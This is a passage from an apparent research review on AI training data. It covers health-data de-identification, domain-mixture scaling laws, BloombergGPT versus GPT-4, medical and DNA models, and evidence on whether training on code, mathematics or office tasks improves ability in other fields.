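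Health records face stricter rules. In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA generally lets a hospital share records without patients' permission once it has de-identified them. The hospital can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most address details and all dates more exact than the year, or have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, which may allow it to keep more detail. Exact dates matter for training because a model can't learn how an infection develops over the ten days after an operation from records that give only the year.

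Scattered ownership makes this harder. Joining one patient's records from a hospital, a pharmacy, an insurer and a family doctor requires something that identifies the patient, and de-identification removes it. The holders can replace names with codes, but they all have to use the same code for each patient and agree on who may keep the key. A developer might therefore get permission from all four and still be unable to link their records.

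Copyright can also restrict the use of specialised data that anyone can pay to read. In February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair-use defence. Ross had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The tool didn't generate text, so the decision may not apply directly to language models. But it suggests courts will be less sympathetic when a developer uses a field's reference material to compete with the publisher.

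Governments can bring scattered data owners together. China's National Data Administration announced a plan in June 2026 to build validated training datasets by 2028 in fields including health care, finance, manufacturing and energy, according to Stan. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, compared with nearly half for English, so China has a stronger reason to try. The plan could show how much usable data a state can collect when private companies can't, but Chinese publishers are already adding clauses that forbid AI training.

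### What would settle how much is usable

Researchers could replace several guesses about online video with measurements by watching a random sample of 10,000 clips and recording how many are copies, how many contain speech and how often anything new happens in the picture. The sample would also need to cover the social networks that Epoch AI's count may have missed.

An experiment is needed to find how much video is as useful for training as a given amount of text. A developer could take a model trained on text, measure its gain from another trillion text tokens, and then find how many hours of video produce the same gain. The answer would probably differ between tests of ability, in which case no single figure could express the stock of video in text tokens. Repeating Tong and colleagues' measurements on video, with much larger models, would show whether demand for visual data grows as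 fast as their exponents imply.

The most informative event for access to video would be an appeal court's ruling on a model trained on clips its developer downloaded against a platform's terms. For specialised data, contracts would be better evidence than any estimate of its size in bytes. If hospitals, banks and law firms start selling training rights in large numbers, the terms will show how much of each record remains after names and dates are removed, and how much developers are willing to pay for what remains.

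## What training on one field does for that field

Developers who have permission to train on a field's data usually use it to continue pretraining a finished model. This makes the model better at predicting text from the field, but not always better at the field's tasks. The results so far depend heavily on the model's earlier training data.

### How continued pretraining works

A developer first chooses a base model, and this choice can matter more than the amount of field data. In *D-CPT Law*, Que, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained four sizes of Qwen-1.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on an equal mix of legal and general text, using the same amount of computation for each. The larger models processed fewer tokens because they need more computation per token.

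| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on unseen legal text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.6 billion | 1.49 |
| 1.8 billion | 4.6 billion | 1.42 |
| 4 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.36 |
| 14 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.31 |

The largest model predicted legal text best, although it was trained on only 1/28 as much of it as the smallest model. It had an advantage from its original pretraining, which took far more compute, and it would also take more compute to run.

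Next, the developer mixes some general text into the field data to limit forgetting. Engineers call this replay because it repeats the kind of material the model originally learned from. Companies that release base models often keep the training text private, so other developers have to replay an open collection of web text instead.

The developer also has to set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it almost to zero by the end of pretraining. They need to raise it again for the new material to have much effect, but a high rate also overwrites more of what the model knew. Que and colleagues used a rate of 0.00003 that declined during training. They kept the same schedule throughout, so we can't tell from their results how a different rate would change the balance between learning and forgetting.

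Finally, the developer measures the model's loss on unseen text from the field and on unseen general text, before and after training, to check whether it has improved in the field and whether it has forgotten anything outside it. The developer should then test the model on actual tasks, using a copy of the base model trained only on general text as the control.

### A law for choosing the mixture

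Too little replay damages the model's general abilities, and too much wastes computing power on text the model already handles well. Developers used to choose the proportions by habit or by trying several. Que and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the result. They trained Qwen models of 0.5 billion, 1.8 billion and 4 billion parameters on nine mixtures, from entirely general text to entirely field text, using up to 26 billion tokens. The fields were code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. They then fitted this:

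L = E + A/N^a + B × r^h / D^b + C/(r + s)^g

L, E, N and D mean the same as in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The new variable, *r*, is the share of training data of the same kind as the text the model has to predict, so it is the share of chemistry text when the formula gives the loss on chemistry, and the share of general text when it gives the loss on general text. The fitted constants differ between the two cases. If *r* stays fixed, the formula reduces to the older law.

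The last term is the penalty for having too little of the relevant text. The constant *s*, typically about 0.1, keeps this penalty finite when *r* is zero. The first small portion of replay helps far more than the last, because with *s* at 0.1, raising *r* from zero to 10 percent doubles *r + s*, while raising it from 90 to 100 percent increases *r + s* by only a tenth.

The term with D is the loss that further training can still remove. Que and colleagues require *h* to be greater than 1, so this term shrinks quickly as the relevant share falls. If *h* were 2, for example, a share of 10 percent would reduce the term to a hundredth of its value at a 100 percent share. Training for longer would then hardly help, because nearly all the extra tokens would be of the other kind.

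One of their examples uses a model with 1.8 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of further training, meant to teach it chemistry. Before this training, its loss on general text is 2.8602. The developer will accept an increase of 3 percent, which sets a ceiling of

2.8602 × 1.03 = 2.9460

Adding chemistry text lowers the chemistry loss but raises the general loss, so the best mixture has as much chemistry as possible while keeping the general loss under the ceiling. According to the fitted law, that mixture is 92.4 percent chemistry, or 9.24 billion tokens of chemistry and 0.76 billion of general text. The law predicts a general loss of 2.9458 and a chemistry loss of 1.7284. When Que and colleagues trained the model on this mixture, they measured 2.9445 and 1.7291.

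The prediction is very close, but the 3 percent allowance is larger than it sounds. It lets loss rise by 0.084, which raises perplexity by about 9 percent. Training on the remaining web text might lower a large model's loss by only 0.02 to 0.05. The models and test texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a developer could easily give up more general ability than that text would add.

The formula is also least reliable when the mixture contains little general text, because it can't describe a general loss that rises during training. In experiments with legal text, the general loss kept rising when general text made up 5 percent or less of the mixture, and kept falling when it made up more than 10 percent. In all six fields the turning point was below 10 percent, and the chemistry mixture, with 7.6 percent general text, is uncomfortably close to it.

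Field data may also be in short supply. Que and colleagues calculated that, with 5 billion tokens of music data and unlimited general text, music should make up 73.2 percent of the mixture. The measured music loss was 0.731 at that share, 0.740 at 80 percent and 0.749 at 20 percent, so some general text evidently helped the model predict music. But the loss at 71 percent was 0.739, so a change of about two percentage points in the mixture moved the loss by almost half the full range they saw. The exact optimum may be partly due to chance.

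Other researchers have chosen the data mixture in similar ways. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) relates loss to the mixture and the number of training tokens, and looks for a mixture that improves performance in the field while maintaining it on general data. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the most widely adopted basis for choosing a mixture is a trade-off between general and field-specific ability.

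These laws reduce the computing needed to plan continued pretraining, though fitting the one by Que and colleagues took the equivalent of about 150,000 hours on a single A100 chip. Their data was plentiful in all six fields, so their formula doesn't include the penalty for repetition that Lovelace and colleagues measured. More importantly, the formula predicts loss, not skill at tasks in the field. A model might predict legal prose better because it has picked up lawyers' phrasing, without becoming better at finding the flaw in a contract.

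### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg, which sells financial news and data, took the more expensive approach of training a model with 50 billion parameters from scratch (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*). It collected 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, and trained the model on 569 billion tokens from the combined set. The general text served much the same purpose as replay. Most of the financial text, 298 billion tokens, came from websites that Bloomberg chose as relevant to finance.

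BloombergGPT's results looked like a success for specialised data. It averaged 62.5 on five public tests of financial tasks, while BLOOM, the best of the three general models that Wu and colleagues tested, averaged 54.4 even though it had 176 billion parameters.

Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's general models on the same kinds of task in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* The table below also includes small models that other researchers had trained on labelled examples of each task. The scores for questions on company reports are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

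| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on company reports | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment in news and microblogs | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment in financial news sentences | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

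GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. Its largest lead on a reasoning task was 33 points, on questions about company reports where a model has to combine figures from tables over several turns of a conversation. BloombergGPT was slightly better only at finding names.

The financial text may still have helped. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 won because it was larger, and OpenAI had also trained it with human feedback. Its undisclosed training data may also have included plenty of financial text. The comparison shows that a strong general model can overcome a specialist's advantage in data, but we can't tell from it how good GPT-4 would have become with Bloomberg's archive.

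The small models' performance can depend heavily on how closely their training examples match the task. The one that found names best used a conditional random field, a much older statistical method for labelling words in a sentence. It scored 82.7 after training on agreements similar to those in the test, but only 17.2 after training on a general collection. For a narrow and repetitive task, a few thousand well-matched examples may help more than billions of tokens about the field, though the resulting model can do nothing else.

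### Bloomberg's private tests

Bloomberg, which owns some of the text it trained on, also tested its model on tasks from its own business, using documents that its financial experts and contractors had labelled. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 across five tests of sentiment, such as judging whether a story would raise or lower investors' confidence in a company. The best rival, the 66-billion-parameter OPT, averaged 35.8.

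Part of that gap may reflect the rival models' failure to follow the task rather than a lack of financial knowledge. On the test about company news, BloombergGPT scored 79.6, while its rivals scored between 14 and 21. Random guessing among the three labels would score at least 33 on this measure, so the rivals probably gave the same wrong label repeatedly. On social media posts, where all the models could do the task, BloombergGPT scored only one point higher than OPT.

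Another pair of tests better shows what the model learned from the financial text. In one, the model has to find the names of companies, people and places in a passage. In the other, it has to give each company's stock-market ticker, which requires knowing, for example, that Apple trades as AAPL.

| Average F1 score over seven kinds of document | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
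| Finding names | 62.6 | 59.8 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Giving companies' tickers | 64.8 | 39.3 | 58.8 | 45.4 |

BLOOM was slightly better than BloombergGPT at finding names but scored 19 points lower when the task required tickers. BloombergGPT had apparently learned facts from the financial text that BLOOM lacked. But OPT did much better than BLOOM on the ticker task, and it beat BloombergGPT on social media, where people often write the ticker themselves and the model only has to copy it.

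BloombergGPT's advantage in predicting unseen financial documents was also greatest for company filings. Public documents like these can still be new to a model. Wu and colleagues point out that companies usually publish filings as PDFs, which existing training collections had left out.

The contribution of Bloomberg's private text is harder to determine. Documents by its own journalists and analysts made up only 0.7 percent of the training collection, and Wu and colleagues didn't train a second model without them, so the tests measure the value of the whole financial collection. The researchers also say that unlabelled copies of the test documents were probably in the training data, which would have raised the model's scores somewhat. The tests don't include GPT-4.

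### Medical models and the models they came from

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models, each with the general model its developers had started from. The pairs ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same design and size and differed only in the extra medical training, so the comparison could isolate the effect of field data, which comparing unrelated models can't do.

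Jeong and colleagues also made sure that the wording of the questions didn't favour either model. They combined eleven prompt formats, ten of their own and a standard one, with ten sets of worked examples. For each model and each set of questions, they chose whichever of the 110 combinations worked best on practice questions and used it for the real test. To allow for luck, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, and counted a win only if the 95 percent interval for the difference in accuracy lay above zero.

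With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1 percent of the comparisons against their base models, tied 49.8 percent and lost 38.2 percent. Most did not reliably improve, and several got worse. The clearest exception was BioMistral-7B, which won 46 percent and lost none, but its base model was fairly weak at medicine.

Earlier claims of success often relied on weaker comparisons. When Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty, that model's win rate on prompts without worked examples rose from 9.4 percent to 70.5 percent. The prompt formats could differ in ways that seem trivial, such as using hash signs rather than asterisks around the word "Question".

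A longer version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covers ten medical models and adds questions about real clinical notes. It also tests the effect of fine-tuning both models in a pair, which means training them further on examples of each task.

| Questions and method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
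| Clinical notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

After fine-tuning, the medical models had an average advantage of only 1.6 percentage points on questions of medical knowledge. Models built on the newer Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on Llama 2. The gains were probably small because the base models had already been trained on much of the same material, so continued pretraining largely repeated it. Nearly all the medical models in the first study were further trained mainly on PubMed, a public collection of biomedical papers that open training sets for general models often include too.

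Another reason for the results on clinical notes is that doctors' notes, full of abbreviations and broken sentences, are almost a different field from the journal articles used for the extra training. Hardly any of the medical training data came from private records, so the study is weak evidence against DePue's plan to collect them. A model trained on millions of real notes might do much better on new ones. The study also used only questions with fixed answers, so it didn't test whether medical training improves a written diagnosis or a conversation with a patient.

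These comparisons are too old to establish whether specialised or general models lead in medicine or finance in October 2026, or by how much. The finance results date from mid-2023, and the medical models were built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and an early Mistral model. General models have improved a great deal since then, but specialists can also be built on the better models. For law, the experiments by Que and colleagues measured only loss. Settling the question would require comparing a current specialist with its own base model and with a leading general model, giving all three the same documents to consult and equally careful prompts. The first comparison would show what the field data added, and the second would show whether the specialist is worth using.

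### DNA, which general text hardly contains

Genomes offer much more room for gains within their own field. Many web pages explain that mutations in the BRCA1 gene can raise the risk of breast cancer, but ordinary text contains few long stretches of DNA. A language model can therefore learn a good deal about genetics from text without learning how genomes are put together.

Evo 2, a model from the research organisation Arc Institute and the chip company Nvidia, learned from DNA alone. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that the model's training data contained 9 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of the genetic code. That is more than half the number of tokens in Llama 3's training text. The Arc Institute's progress report, *Evo 2*, describes the sequences as coming from all domains of life, including bacteria and the viruses that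 infect them.

The training task resembles ordinary pretraining, except that the model predicts the next letter of DNA instead of the next piece of a word. This can teach it biology because natural selection leaves patterns in DNA. If a mutation usually kills an organism or stops it from reproducing, few living things will carry it, and a good model will learn to assign it a low probability.

A researcher can assess a mutation by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the sequence with and without it. This doesn't require training the model on a list of dangerous mutations first. In an invented example, the natural logarithm of the probability is −1,200 for the normal sequence and −1,206 for a version with one letter changed. The changed version is then about 400 times less probable (*e*⁶ ≈ 403), and the mutation may well be harmful. If another change lowers the logarithm by only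 0.2, it is probably harmless.

The news report *Evo 2 Trained on 128,000 Genomes Can Now Design Bacterial-Scale DNA* (2026) says that Evo 2 predicted the effects of BRCA1 mutations with over 90 percent accuracy in early tests. How impressive that is depends on how many of the mutations were harmless. If 80 out of 100 were, a program that called every mutation harmless would be right 80 percent of the time. Still, Evo 2 had learned something useful about BRCA1 mutations from raw sequences, without ever seeing a labelled one.

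Evo 2 is a clear example of field data creating an ability that was otherwise missing, but the gain stays inside its field, and the model can't process English text. Its developers didn't start from a language model, so it had no earlier abilities to lose. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer added the same DNA data to a general model's training. The supply of this data is also limited. Epoch AI estimates it at tens of trillions of tokens, and Evo 2 may already have used a large part of that.

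### When field data helps

The strongest explanation for these mixed results is that field data helps most when the base model hasn't already been trained on it. DNA is the extreme case, and company filings are a milder one. PubMed articles, which many base models had already been trained on, added little. The argument for more code and mathematics data is different, because training on it may also improve reasoning in other fields.

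Field data should also help more when a task depends on facts than when it depends on reasoning. BloombergGPT's ability to supply tickers fits this, as does GPT-4's large lead over BloombergGPT on questions that required calculation. But the two models differed in so many ways that GPT-4's lead is poor evidence about reasoning in particular. Facts are also the easiest thing to supply without training, because a model can look them up.

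The medical results give little support to the idea that a small base model might benefit more than a large one because it has less room to store rare facts from general text. In the tests with three worked examples, BioMistral-7B improved on its base, while two other models of the same size lost 77 and 92 percent of their comparisons. Of the three 70-billion-parameter models, one won 31 percent and lost none, and the other two lost more often than they won. The quality of the base model and of the medical training seems to have mattered more than size, at least between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

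An experiment could separate the effects of missing data, small model size and questions that require recalled facts. A developer would pretrain models of, say, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each with and without the field's documents. The developer would then continue pretraining one copy of each of the four models on the field and another on the same amount of general text. Every copy would answer questions that require a fact from the field, such as the highest safe dose of a drug, and solve problems that supply the fact but require reasoning with it, such as working out a dose for a patient with failing kidneys.

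If the gains come from filling in missing data, field training should mainly help models that hadn't already been trained on the documents. If model size matters, smaller models should gain more even when they had been trained on them. If the benefit consists of facts, it should largely disappear on problems that supply those facts. Some of these effects may have the same cause, because a small model that was trained on a fact once but didn't retain it is in much the same position as a model that was never trained on it.

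A cheaper version would use documents published after the base model's training ended. Bloomberg, for example, could train one copy of a model on the latest company filings and another on an equal number of older filings known to be in its original training data, then test both copies on questions about the companies in each set. The new filings contain new facts in a familiar style. If only the copy trained on them improves, and only on questions about those facts, Bloomberg would be better off giving the model a way to look up filings than retraining it every quarter.

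## Whether specialised data improves ability outside its field

Specialised data can replace general text as a source of gains only if training on one field also helps in others. Researchers have looked for this transfer mostly in code, partly because code is plentiful and partly because a program, like a careful argument, proceeds step by step. Mathematics is the next most studied field, usually as material for RL. Direct tests on medicine, law and office work are mostly very recent.

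### Early experiments with code

Code made up 4.5 percent of the training data for Llama 2 and 17 percent for Llama 3, at a time when there was little evidence about how it affected other abilities. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest early test in *To Code, or Not to Code?*. They trained 64 models, with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, and compared versions trained on the same number of tokens. One version was trained only on text, and another on half code and half text throughout. Others started on code or the even mix, then switched to text with about 10 percent code.

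The version that began on the even mix and then switched did best overall. It scored 8.2 percent higher than the text-only model on tests of reasoning in ordinary language and 4.1 percent higher on general knowledge. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 on the reasoning tests would become about 54. The order of training mattered a lot. The version trained on half code throughout improved by only 3.2 percent on reasoning, and the published ratios imply that its general knowledge score fell about 15 percent below the text-only model's. Replacing some of the web code with a small, higher-quality set of verified Python problems raised reasoning scores by a further 9 percent.

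Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used smaller models of 374 million parameters and trained five copies of each to account for random variation between runs. In some runs they replaced text with code, keeping the total at 132 billion tokens. In others they kept all the text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code, which is closer to the situation of a developer who has used up the available text.

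Code helped when the answer had a formal structure. One task is to turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a logical expression that records who ate what and where the cake was. On a harder version that puts familiar phrases in unfamiliar positions, the fitted line rises by about 15 points between no code and all code in the training data. Petty and colleagues checked whether the models had only become better at closing brackets, and found that the share of outputs with balanced brackets hardly changed. Multi-digit arithmetic also improved.

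Code made the models worse at other tasks, including rewriting active sentences as passive ones, working out what a speaker implies, and answering simple general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. This also happened in runs that kept all the text, so a shortage of text can't fully explain it. Across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, code widened the spread of results and strengthened the gains at the top, but its average effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's discussion is more positive and describes a significant overall improvement.

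### What later studies of code changed

The most important advance since then is a more precise definition of code. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. They separated bare programs, which have no comments or explanations, from pages that mix code with prose, such as a worked finance problem with a few lines of Python. They then removed the bare programs and replaced them with more of everything else. The models became much worse at programming, as expected, but better at mathematics. They estimated that including bare programs lowered scores on mathematical tests by 14 percent, with most of the loss on hard problems.

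Part of that drop occurred because the number of tokens was fixed, so the model without programs had more mathematics to learn from. A developer who has run out of good mathematical text would not have to give up mathematics to add code. Still, the code did not make up for any of the lost mathematics, as it should have if it were a strong general aid to reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues think earlier researchers credited code with gains that came from the explanations around it. Petty and colleagues had left the comments in their code and suspected the comments might matter. If Zhao and colleagues are right, their explanation supports Levine's view that models gain ability from written human thinking, and the worked reasoning of an engineer or a doctor might transfer as well as a programmer's. But the two removal experiments took out only bare programs and mathematics, not the mixed pages,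 so the idea remains an inference. A related result supports it. When the researchers raised the share of densely structured, multi-step problems while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same, scores on hard problems rose substantially and programming scores fell by only about 1 percent.

More code also seems to weaken everyday physical sense. Zhao and colleagues saw this on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests about ordinary situations and how they are likely to continue. *The Magic Correlations* (2026), which compares nine data mixtures with 25 to 45 percent code, reports strong negative correlations between the share of code and scores on the same two tests (−0.77 and −0.94) in models with a billion parameters. It also reports positive correlations of 0.24 to 0.51 between code and scores on questions about social situations, but with only nine mixtures, chance could easily produce these.

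Other researchers have fine-tuned finished models on small amounts of code, which takes much less compute but gives results that are harder to interpret. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares four treatments of 14 base models: no further training, training on code, training on prose, and an equal mix. A treatment that included code came first on 64 percent of language tasks, but half of the treatments included code, and chance alone would give about two-thirds if the models with no further training rarely won. The figure for tasks in mathematics and code understanding was 86 percent, which is better evidence. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) finds that the benefit peaks with programs of moderate complexity.

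Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, fine-tuned six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, each on 1,706 short programming problems. Each model's average score on five question-answering tests rose, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Of the 30 individual scores, 26 improved. The four that fell were all on professional material, with two in law, one in medical calculation and one in finance.

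Much of this may not be transfer of programming skill, because programming itself got worse in three of the six models, by 6.5 points in one case. The training may instead have made the models' answers tidier or more direct. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no version trained on an equal amount of prose. They also ran no significance tests.

These results suggest that a developer can't predict transfer from how well a model learns the training field. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) tests transfer in the other direction, from other tasks to code, by varying 30 percent of the pretraining data and keeping the rest fixed. The kinds of task that models learned most easily were not the ones that helped most with code. A scheduler that chose data automatically based on the loss cut the most relevant source to under 5 percent of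 the mixture, and the resulting model did worse than three models trained with fixed proportions. Developers who buy data because it produces quick gains in its own field could make the same mistake.

### Mathematics, by practice and by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models, trained by other teams, that did well at mathematics. Those trained with RL generally kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics, while those fine-tuned on worked solutions often lost some. Because the models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also trained two versions of a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematical problems. They trained one with RL, where the only feedback was whether its answers were right, and fine-tuned the other on solutions written by a larger model.

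| Test | Base model | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench, harder mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Average for mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
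| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA, healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Average for other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Average of four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

For the RL version, using the averages before rounding:

in-field gain = 53.83 − 27.65 = 26.18 points

transfer to other reasoning = 50.98 − 30.15 = 20.83 points

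ratio = 20.83 / 26.18 = 0.80

The RL model gained 0.8 of a point in other kinds of reasoning for every point it gained in mathematics, which would be remarkable. However, the published table gives 60.0 as its average for other reasoning, while its four scores average 51.0. On the four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, it gained 7.6 points, or 0.29 of a point for every point gained in mathematics. Training by imitation produced nearly as large a gain in mathematics but lowered the model's score on those tests by 24.5 points.

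Most of the transfer to other reasoning comes from one test, ACPBench. Its questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so random guessing should score well above the base model's 10.7. The base model probably failed to give answers in a form the grader could read. Both trained versions gained more than 50 points, as did a third that had barely improved at mathematics. Without ACPBench, the RL model's transfer falls to 9.5 points and the ratio to 0.36, and the imitating model's transfer almost disappears.

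The choice of formula also affects the result. Huan and colleagues define a "transferability index" that divides each gain by the base model's score, so a jump from a very low score counts heavily. By that formula, the RL model's index is about 84 percent with ACPBench and about 15 percent without it. The index in their table, 79.6, instead matches the simple ratio of points.

Even at the smaller ratio, the gains in science and programming are real. The contrast between the two methods is convincing and has a reasonable explanation. In RL the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly strengthens things it already sometimes did, whereas imitation makes it adopt another model's habits word by word. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the RL version differed noticeably from the base model's likely wording at 14 tokens, compared with 158 for the imitating version,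 many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long calculation.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports a much less favourable result for RL. After 100 steps of practice on mathematics, accuracy rose by 1.7 points in mathematics and fell by 0.3 outside it, and the gap widened with further training. Differences between the starting models may explain some of the disagreement. A base model like the one Huan and colleagues used can gain a lot on many tests just by learning to answer properly, whereas a model that already answers properly can't improve this way.

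### Fields that help each other and fields that don't

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a dataset of problems in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time and tested each model on all six fields.

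Models improved at mathematics, programming and science when they practised on other fields. They improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless they practised on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so practice of almost any kind brought it out, while the other fields required new skills. Within mathematics and programming, practice on other fields helped most on the easier tests and little on the hardest.

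Training on specialised data can improve ability in some other fields but not in others. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained only on mathematics, has 32 billion parameters and the same base as the final Guru model of that size. It scored higher than the Guru model on AIME 2024 (47.5 against 34.9) and on GPQA's science questions (55.7 against 50.6), but much lower on a logic puzzle about which neighbour owns the zebra (0.5 against 45.2). Testing it only on science would have given too favourable a picture of how well mathematical training transfers.

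Training on harder problems can reduce a model's ability in other fields. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.9 points on AIME but lost 9.2 on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. This matters because developers now buy expert-written problems, which vendors make as hard as they can. Training on a mixture of all six fields worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone, so a developer could combine them without much loss.

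Both experiments used Qwen models, which makes their results for mathematics less certain. As Cheng and colleagues point out, other researchers have improved Qwen's mathematics by rewarding random or even wrong answers, and this works much less well on other families of models. A gain in mathematics after practice on tables is therefore weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from the tables. Cheng and colleagues also saved the version of each model with the best average across all the tests, which favours versions that happened to do well outside the field they were trained in.

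### From office work to software

Mathematics problems are cheap and have short answers, so they are a poor substitute for the workplace data that DePue wants to collect. The closest test of such data is *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), by Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at the data vendor Surge AI. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 simulated office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. A task might be to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to cancel. A program checked the final state of the files and services against several criteria, and the model's reward was the share of criteria it met.

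| Test | Before | After | Gain | Gain divided by in-field gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 | 1.00 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| BFCL-V4, calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, fixing real software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 | 0.33 |

The ratios are rough because the in-field gain is only seven more successes on 40 new office tasks. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is much firmer because it rests on 731 tasks. The trained model solved 77 that the base model had failed and, judging by the totals, failed about 35 that the base model had solved. Chance differences between tasks would very rarely produce such a lopsided split, but Ritchie and colleagues trained only one model once, and another run might have turned out differently.

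The trained model also worked differently. It ran formal tests in 73 percent of software tasks, up from 38 percent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. In one task that required replacing part of a program's interface, the base model stopped after checking that the new functions existed, while the trained model searched for other code that still used the old ones. In an office task about a library catalogue, the trained model confirmed that it had read the whole file before relying on the contents. Ritchie and colleagues chose these cases from tasks that only the trained model passed, so they illustrate the change but don't show how common it was.

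It is less clear that the office tasks caused the gain. Before RL, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another company's model. It may have learned to check its work from these attempts, and practice on any long tasks might have taught it the same habit. Nobody trained a copy on the imitation stage alone, or gave another copy an equal amount of software practice. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro after practice on coding itself, slightly less than the gain after the office tasks, but it used a different model, so its result can't replace the missing comparison. It does show that practice on code improves results on other coding tests, including two that used software tools absent from training.

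### Why practice in one field might help in another

One explanation is that many fields share a structure. Proving a theorem, fixing a program and planning a budget all require breaking a goal into steps, keeping track of intermediate results and checking them. Ritchie and colleagues favour a version of this explanation. A clean test is to train on tasks that have the structure but almost no subject matter. *GlyphBench* (2026), which comes close to this, reports that RL on 100 games improved performance on 31 outside reasoning tasks more than RL on mathematics or code did in the same setting. That result supports the idea of shared structure, but it also weakens the case for buying specialised data, because developers can generate games cheaply and without experts. A stricter test would keep the subject fixed and vary the structure, for example by comparing equal amounts of training on long,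 branching tasks and on short questions that use the same office documents.

It is also possible that training teaches no new skill and only makes the model use the skills it has more reliably. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.95^64 = 0.96

Pass@k measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 50 percent, the measured improvement will be large with one attempt but almost zero with 64. Cheng and colleagues found that on AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its RL-trained version at 64 attempts. On the zebra puzzle, the trained version stayed ahead, so RL seems to have added something new there. They caution that pass@k also depends on how randomly the model chooses its words.

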